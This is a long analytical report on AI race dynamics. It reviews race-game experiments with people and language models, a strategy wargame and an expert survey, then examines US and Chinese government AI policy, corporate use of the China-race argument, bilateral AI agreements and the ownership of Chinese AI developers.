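Over a whole race, though, players can score more by being careful. In a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 61 points if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. The 10 percent group therefore faced hardly any dilemma, since two players could expect slightly more points if both chose Unsafe than if both chose Safe.

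### Did falling behind make people less safe?

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk to predict Unsafe choices. They measured that taste by having each player pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points.

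Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing some of these results. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, which is higher by about a third of a standard deviation. So players responded somewhat to the size of the risk, but not to the difference between 60 and 90 percent.

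The other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to testing for them beforehand. The clearest is that players tended to copy their opponent. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. The type of regression the researchers had planned, which gives each pair its own baseline, produced a smaller estimate that narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that were aggressive throughout.

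OpenAI's framework contains a formal version of the same response, since a rival's careless release can allow the company to lower its own safeguards.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left each player's first choice out of the regression. The effect also reversed if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

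Part of the difficulty is that a player can get ahead in the game only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. That makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of being a bold player, and it could hide a real fear of falling behind. The data are more consistent with players matching an aggressive rival than with falling behind driving unsafe development.

### Language models play the same game

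In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported what happened when language models played against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 |
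| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 |
| People | 56 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83 |

A seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

The averages don't show how extreme some strategies were. After the first round, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues found eleven patterns of play across the races. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its mix of strategies was different.

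The models' choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so these results don't show that one developer's models are safer than another's. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a description of the company's executive, and changing it from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured taste for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe choices (−0.015).

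It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its comprehension. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the position after a new round only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood the game better, but they did not take the same test, so their choices are weak evidence of strategy.

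Standard theory did not predict the human results well either. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its main setting, the model predicted rates of Unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels, but the rates among people were 64, 56 and 56 percent. The model fit better only when they assumed that players responded weakly to payoffs and often changed strategy at random.

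**Adding more companies.** Pham and colleagues also had two OpenAI models play races with three, four and five companies:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano (% Unsafe) | GPT-5.4-nano (% Unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 84.0 |

Most of the formal models predict more danger with more competitors, but these races are a poor test of that because the payoffs changed with the number of companies. The game splits a fixed benefit among all the companies in each round, so when everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 point in a two-company race and 0.33 with three, breaks even with four and loses 0.2 with five. Any change in behaviour could come from the smaller rewards, the longer prompts or the extra rivals. There were also only ten races for each combination of AI model, risk level and number of companies.

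GPT-5-nano's choices at first seem to support the idea that falling behind makes players less safe. Without a description of the executive, it chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading. With the most risk-seeking descriptions, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this reflects the problem described above, that a company usually leads because it has already chosen Unsafe more often.

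### When players take the part of governments

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, the teams divide their research effort between AI technologies and choose a limited number of policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a cyberattack. They can keep their decisions secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the patterns in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

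The company teams usually raced each other. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. American companies then tended to side with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Spying was widespread and included the theft of model weights and research secrets.

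Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not rank company and state teams by how hard they raced. Company teams made much of the cutback in safety, and state teams turned the contest into a military one. However, state teams also brought about most of the cooperation, which usually required them to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them. Even then, deception was common. Of the three claims about where the danger comes from, these games best fit the claim that corporate and state rivalries intensify each other.

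The fact that teams raced proves little, because the designers built the game to simulate a race and gave each team conditions for victory. Observations of how the races developed are more informative, but they depend on the facilitators' judgement. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author, who ran no games, had each facilitator list their impressions separately before they compared notes. This made it less likely that one facilitator's memory shaped the others' lists, but the facilitators had already been exchanging lessons for years.

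The players were also unusual. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Of the in-person games, 21 were in Britain and none were in China. The facilitators' remark that China was generally "more consistent and rational" than the United States about reducing risk may therefore reflect how Westerners imagine the Chinese government more than how it would act.

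These impressions help identify ways a race could go wrong, such as a losing state attacking before the winner can deploy its AI, but they are not good evidence of how likely each one is.

### What 272 experts thought of the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

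Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics". For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. An expert who split the points evenly between level 3 (substantial) and level 4 (severe) would give it a mean severity of 3.5. Level 5, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm such as lasting authoritarian rule.

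They did this for a world that carries on as usual and for one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These are the four risks with the highest mean severity if things carry on as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, as usual (%) | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic efforts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 | 12 |
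| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6 | 7 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 | 12 |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0 | 11 |

The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half when they assumed pragmatic efforts to address it, a larger proportional drop than for the other three risks. They may think racing is easier to fix. But Saeri and colleagues did not say what those efforts would include, so some experts may have pictured a binding rule on the pace of AI development and others an industry code of conduct.

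The percentages are also uncertain: the 95 percent interval for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0 to 21.6, so its exact place in the ranking means little. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, so few would have had direct experience of a race.

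The survey doesn't show whether experts consider corporate or state rivalry worse, because it defined competitive dynamics as competition by "AI developers or state-like actors", which covers both. An expert who feared only OpenAI's rivalry with Google could have given the same answers as one who feared only America's rivalry with China.

The Delphi study's agreement with the other research is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies share authors. Saeri was the fourth author, who collected the facilitators' impressions of Intelligence Rising. Han co-wrote both race experiments and is one of the Delphi study's many authors.

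### How far can these results transfer to companies and governments?

The human experiment is the only one of these studies in which real people had money at stake, and their bonus could be at most £5. A person may gamble £2 for fun, but a company's board would not gamble its business that way. Each player also decided alone, within two minutes. Real decisions to release a model go through safety teams, lawyers and directors, and a military decision would involve generals and ministers. Those people might stop a reckless choice, but they might also press for speed.

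Players knew the exact odds, whereas no developer knows the probability that its next model will cause a disaster. That uncertainty could make a company more careful, or let it believe whichever estimate suits its plans.

The experiment also left out harm to other people, since a setback hurt only the winner. Players therefore had one less reason to hurry than a real developer, whose mistakes would partly fall on the public. On the other hand, they had no customers, regulators or reputation to worry about, and they could not negotiate. It is hard to say which omissions matter more, so the 56 percent rate of Unsafe choices cannot serve as an estimate of how often companies would cut corners.

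Every player also had a rival. The unsafe option earned more points in each round, whatever the opponent did, so some people may have chosen it for the extra points. To show that competition makes people act less safely, researchers would need to compare these players with others who develop the technology alone or race for a smaller prize.

Both race experiments cast every player as a company, so they cannot show whether governments would behave differently. Intelligence Rising includes both roles but gives them different powers, so it cannot separate the effect of being a government from the effect of having an army. A direct test could use the same game and payoffs but tell half the players they run companies and the other half they run countries. Another version could make coming second worse for the countries, since the formal models suggest that the stakes matter more than whether players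 are called companies or countries.

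## How far are the US and Chinese governments racing each other?

American officials describe AI as a race their country must win, while Chinese plans present AI mainly as a way to make the economy more productive. Neither description reveals much about how hard each government is racing, and budgets and orders are better evidence than speeches.

### What Washington says, funds and orders

In a 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. According to the commission's later paper *Two Loops* (2026), the 2024 report defined AGI as systems that equal or beat people in every cognitive domain and outdo the sharpest minds at every task.

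The proposal was not binding, and federal spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project might speed up AI less than the name suggests. In 1944, the original project took a share of American GDP that would be roughly $120 billion a year today. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, and the companies have since raised them. The Pentagon's budget request for AI was $1.8 billion in 2024, up from about $800 million in 2021, according to Transformer. Investors and customers are funding the rapid development of American frontier AI far more than the government is.

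The Biden administration competed mainly by holding China back. According to The Wire China, the hope of reaching AGI first helped motivate its controls on chip exports. At home, Biden required AI companies to report some basic safety information.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Six months later his administration published the AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). The administration wanted to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, build data centres faster and use more AI in government, especially in the armed forces.

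David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's, which did not necessarily mean reaching AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, then let them resume a few months later, as Phenomenal World (2025) describes. Allowing those sales fit Sacks's aim, and a government that expected the first country with AGI to win outright would be unlikely to allow them.

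By September 2026 Trump was talking about AI as a race that someone would win. On a visit to Ireland he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Savage Minds' *Tenants in a Digital Domain*. At his summit with Xi Jinping that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 20 November he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", but Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general, so the slogan doesn't show that his government has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

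The clearest example of an official putting speed before safety concerns the military. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is almost exactly the trade-off in the formal models. But his order was about using AI in the armed forces and did not require any company to train a stronger model.

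The US government may speed up frontier AI development more by declining to restrict developers than by anything it actively does. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. If the government refuses to impose limits on all US developers because of competition with China, those companies remain free to race one another.

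### What Beijing says, funds and orders

In 2017, the State Council set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, its plans have focused on applying AI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, comes closer to an AGI goal, with a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The strength of this commitment depends partly on translation, because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes it as AI with broad abilities that serves development goals, such as higher manufacturing productivity, and contrasts this with the American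 ambition to rival human cognition. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. An official who sees AI this way would care more about how many factories use it than about who builds the best model first.

Decisions about computing power are better evidence than the words a government uses, because a state-led attempt to build AGI would need a large share of the country's best chips in one place. Transformer reported that, as of spring 2026, Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise those chips.

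There is less evidence about the military. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of American export controls, describes all the companies behind China's most advanced models as civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. Even if that is right, it may not matter much, because many of these companies release open weights, which the army could run without signing a contract or telling the developer. It would be more revealing if the army began paying developers to train stronger models than their civilian customers wanted.

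### The case that China is running a different race

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long seen AI as a tool, and asks what it can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals in the next five years. He thinks the AI+ Initiative closely matches how the Party imagined AI six years earlier.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution accepts that China is racing, but not mainly towards AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), he describes races in efficiency, adoption and physical integration (building AI into machines such as robots). He told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about achieving AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about these other races.

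China's strengths would make that a sensible choice. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compared China with a group of advanced economies that they call the G7+ in eight parts of the AI industry:

| Who is ahead | Part of the industry |
|---|---|
| China | Critical raw materials, energy, connected devices |
| G7+ | Semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, connectivity, digital applications and services |
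| Neither | AI models |

China is strong in much of what it takes to put AI into machines, but weak in the chips and data centres that a sprint to AGI would require. Its strengths only partly match what AI adoption requires, because digital applications and services also matter and China is behind in them.

US companies are also spending more on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had raised around $2 billion by spring 2026, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

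This evidence is ambiguous because a government that wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also spend less on training and more on efficiency. Chan attributes the pattern to both Beijing's priorities and the constraints on Chinese companies. If the constraints explain most of it, China's restraint could end when its chip supply improves.

Chinese scientists also disagree about what would lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI needs a body and the ability to interact with the physical world. This gives Beijing a reason to "explore" several paths instead of relying on ever-larger language models. It also makes the two ambitions harder to tell apart, because a scientist who shares that view would count robotics funding as AGI funding.

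Some critics deny that the US and China are racing in the usual sense. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, and the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

### The case that China is racing, or soon will be

The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. A government can support their efforts without setting the goal itself, by funding such companies, supplying them with chips and protecting their secrets.

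The state-controlled Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of investment in AI, and state-backed funds also invest in developers. Huawei is trying to rebuild the semiconductor supply chain inside China. If it succeeds, it will remove the most obvious obstacle to large training runs in China.

American politicians also see chip smuggling as a sign of urgency. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes an April hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the smuggling of advanced chips a "pervasive threat". Smuggling shows strong demand for computing power in China, but companies could want that power to serve their customers.

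China has also become more protective of its researchers. Reuters reported that the authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. The warning may mean that the government sees AI as more than an ordinary industrial tool, although it could also be meant to protect commercial secrets.

Even if Beijing isn't racing hard now, it might start. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. American policy can also affect the debate inside China. When the US AI Action Plan came out, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people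 in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a security dilemma could develop.

### Which observations would settle it?

Much of the evidence in this dispute fits both sides. China would want its own chips whether it planned to build AGI or to automate factories, especially after the United States restricted foreign supply. Other observations would separate the two cases better:

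| Observation | If Beijing mainly wants adoption | If Beijing is sprinting to AGI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the best chips | Many companies, many uses | A few huge training runs under state direction | No concerted move to centralise |
| Open weights | Releases continue, because they spread use | Developers keep their best models secret | Releases continued in summer 2026 |
| Leading researchers | They publish and travel | They stop publishing and disappear from public view | Reported warnings against US travel |
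| Investment in domestic chips | High | High | High |
| Developers' talk of AGI | Common | Common | Common |

The first row matters most because a state-directed project on the scale of the largest American training runs would have to take computing power from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, whose customers would notice the shortage. Open releases are weaker evidence because a government could let companies publish their commercial models while a secret laboratory trained a better one.

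The record to late 2026 fits Chan's and Sheehan's view better. The Chinese government competes hard in chips, manufacturing and adoption, but there is little sign that it has organised a sprint to AGI. This evidence is a much weaker guide to what it will do in two years, because a ministry could order companies to pool their chips long before the next Five-Year Plan.

### How American companies promoted the race

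If China isn't sprinting to AGI, why do so many people in Washington believe it is? In a 2026 study, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced how American technology companies had used the idea of a race with China to promote their own policies. The article in Transformer, which one of the four based largely on the study, draws on newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and submissions to government from 2017 onwards. These are some of its main cases:

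| Year | Who made the argument | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind | Room to innovate without strict rules |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | America was not prepared for China's progress | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
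| 2024 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, through a campaign website | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, SB 1047 |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, funded by Meta | A patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead | Fewer state AI laws |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in its comments on the AI Action Plan | China could overtake America | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

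OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments and used it to support every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that Anthropic and Google also invoked foreign competition in their comments. So the three companies closest to one another at the frontier all cited foreign competition when they asked the government for help. Defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI had used the argument earlier to press for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

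Companies have since spent more to promote this message. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that its backers think would let China gain superiority in AI.

Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project is unusual because an American official later assessed it, and concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

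Examples like these show that companies used the argument, but not how often they used it compared with other arguments, or whether it changed any decisions. Marc Andreessen has said that it works, according to Responsible Statecraft, describing policymakers who favoured regulation until he mentioned China and then decided that American companies had to win. But as an investor who lobbies, he has reason to believe that he persuades people. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his veto message objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. To show that fear of China stops safety bills, researchers would need to compare similar bills whose opponents did and did not use the argument, or find legislators who changed their votes because of it.

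Companies have drawn opposite conclusions about chip export controls from the same story about China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also resisted stronger controls. Anthropic wants tighter controls. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, according to the Cairo Review.

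Each position suits the company that holds it. Tighter controls would reduce Nvidia's sales and weaken Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's leaders also have a safety argument for wanting China further behind, so their commercial interest doesn't prove that profit is their motive. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but he now wants the United States to preserve its lead.

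Some people promoted the race without a commercial interest in it. Researchers at the think tanks RAND and CSET, some of whom worried about catastrophic risks from AI, helped shape the thinking behind Biden's chip controls. Both think tanks received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which has written about this network, discloses that the foundation is also its main funder, so it is part of the network it describes.

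Claims that benefit companies can still be true, but they are worth checking against evidence from people who have nothing to gain. Such evidence does support the companies' claim that China is a serious competitor, since US government tests and Epoch AI's index both put the best Chinese models only months behind. The claim that Beijing is sprinting to AGI has no comparable support. Even a real sprint would not justify every policy the companies want. Looser copyright rules might help American developers train better models, but a state law requiring safety tests could apply equally to any Chinese model sold in that state.

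### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese developers from using distillation. Chinese officials responded quickly. On 14 September, the state-owned newspaper China Daily called the proposal "self-serving" and a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. It compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

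Experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, see no real difference between American executives who want to slow down and politicians who don't, because they say both want to keep China behind. One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wants the others to do so while it keeps going.

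Ma's prediction was already partly wrong, since OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August. But his suspicion has a basis, because if both countries paused and the leader also cut off the follower's access to chips and to the leader's models, the follower could fall further behind when development resumed. Beijing would have little reason to accept such a deal even if it fully shared Amodei's fears.

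Some Chinese officials appear to share these concerns. On the same day as the editorial, China released an updated AI safety governance framework, written by a standards body under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It describes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, the same process on which Amodei had based his case for caution. It also calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction might escape human control.

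The framework is some evidence that Chinese policymakers don't see AI only as a technology like electricity, because it considers AI that designs its own successors. It doesn't show that they are trying to build such AI. A government might study runaway AI because it wants to build it first or because it fears that anyone will build it.

Others doubt China's motives when it talks about safety. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that countries that set international standards can strengthen their technological leadership and keep an edge for their companies. They describe a Chinese campaign to gain that influence at the United Nations and elsewhere. Chinese commentators have the same suspicion about Amodei, that a rival is presenting its own advantage as everyone's safety. Both suspicions can be tested by asking whether the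 proposal would restrain the proposer's own country.

### What the two governments have agreed

The US and Chinese governments were preparing to talk while officials and state media argued. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents.

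The US and Chinese governments use different names for the AI dialogue they agreed to hold. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. China's State Council used almost the same sentences but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless if both governments mean AI in general, but it could matter in a negotiation, because a limit on "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot or no existing system.

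Explaining the American aims in a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Similarly, the United States once told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing test methods could make both countries' AI safer without requiring either to slow down.

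Six days later the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The two presidents still met on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase could cover anything from a hotline to a limit on training AI models. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into its definition.

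Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That would go further than Xi's understanding with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In it, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but did not mention military decisions.

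The agreement also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An officer who approves a list of targets that AI has drawn up in seconds is involved in the decision, but may not have had time to question the list. Hegseth's order to put speed first encourages this kind of quick approval.

The two leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By late November they had announced no limits on how fast either country develops AI, and no inspections, which a mutual pause would need. An incident channel works only if the country that has the incident decides to report it.

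## Who owns China's AI developers?

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would achieve little unless each government could make its own developers comply. The Chinese state owns shares in many AI companies, but that alone does not show that Beijing could do this, because owning shares in a company does not necessarily mean controlling it. A government can also often give orders to companies in which it owns no shares.

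- **Economic interest** is the part of a company's profits and sale value that belongs to a shareholder.
- **Voting control** is the power to choose directors and decide what the company does. Some shares carry many votes and others carry none.
- **Legal authority** is a government's power over any company on its territory, through licences, orders and fines.

Someone with a pension has an economic interest in hundreds of companies and usually votes in none of them, while a founder with special shares can own a small part of a company and hold most of its votes.

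### Following the money through a fund

State money often reaches Chinese AI companies through investment funds, so the government doesn't appear on the list of shareholders. Look-through ownership measures these indirect stakes by tracing each shareholder back to its final owners and multiplying the percentages along the way.

If a fund owns 11.8 percent of a company and a city government supplied 40 percent of the fund's money, the city's look-through share of the company is 0.40 × 11.8, or about 4.7 percent. If the city had instead invested in the fund through a holding company that it only half owned, its share would be about 2.4 percent.

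The 4.7 percent measures only the city's economic interest. The fund's manager normally votes the whole 11.8 percent. If the manager is a private firm, the city may have no say in how those shares are voted. If the city controls the manager, it directs the votes of the full 11.8 percent, more than twice its look-through share.

### Five developers compared

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) applies this method to five independent developers, using Chinese company records as of 6 August. WireScreen sells ownership data, so it benefits if hidden state money looks important, and its figures need checking. The table uses WireScreen's figures for every company except DeepSeek, which has since sold more shares.

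| Developer | Founder's holding or control | State share | Large technology shareholders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 67.4% | About 5% (estimate) | Tencent, CATL, NetEase, Meituan | November 2026 |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1% | Alibaba, Tencent | August 2026 |
| StepFun | 99% on an outdated register | State investors, size unknown | Tencent | Before April 2026 |
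| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares and 72.1% of votes | No figure given | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent | Votes January 2026, shares July and August |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Eight allied shareholders, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Tencent, Ant, Meituan | Prospectus for January 2026 listing |

The percentages for MiniMax cover the whole group, because its parent company is listed in Hong Kong, but those for Moonshot and StepFun cover only the Chinese operating company. Many Chinese start-ups place their operating company under a holding company, usually registered in the Cayman Islands, and foreign venture funds buy shares in the holding company. Chinese records do not show who owns the holding company.

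The lower register can be misleading, as in the case of StepFun's 99 percent. That figure cannot reflect who funded the company, since Tencent and other investors had put money in, probably through the company abroad. StepFun dismantled its two-layer structure in April 2026 and is rebuilding its register. Shanghai state funds, the insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital all joined its January funding round, so the new register should show a state share.

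WireScreen's figures for Zhipu are its most dependable, because Zhipu published them in its listing prospectus. The state's share of the company is 8.4 percent if a public university counts as part of the state, and 4.9 percent if it doesn't.

Tencent has invested in all five developers and Alibaba in three, and both also train their own models. A company that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival succeeds. In Armstrong's model, this would mean lower enmity and a safer race. Most of these stakes are probably too small to make much difference.

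### DeepSeek sells shares but keeps the votes

Liang Wenfeng paid for DeepSeek out of his hedge fund until June 2026, when the company first took outside money. It raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang himself. According to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, he mainly wanted a market price for the company so that he could offer researchers share options and stop rivals from hiring them away. DeepSeek did not need the money to survive, so he could set the terms.

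Those terms were unusual. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and most other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and could not sell for five years. The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which bought shares directly, can vote them and can sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Unnamed people close to the deal described the terms, and Reuters could not independently verify them.

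WireScreen put the fund's stake in DeepSeek at 0.28 percent. The fund invested about 0.98 billion yuan, and in May *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the round could value DeepSeek at more than 350 billion yuan. The investment is 0.28 percent of 350 billion yuan, which is consistent with WireScreen's figure.

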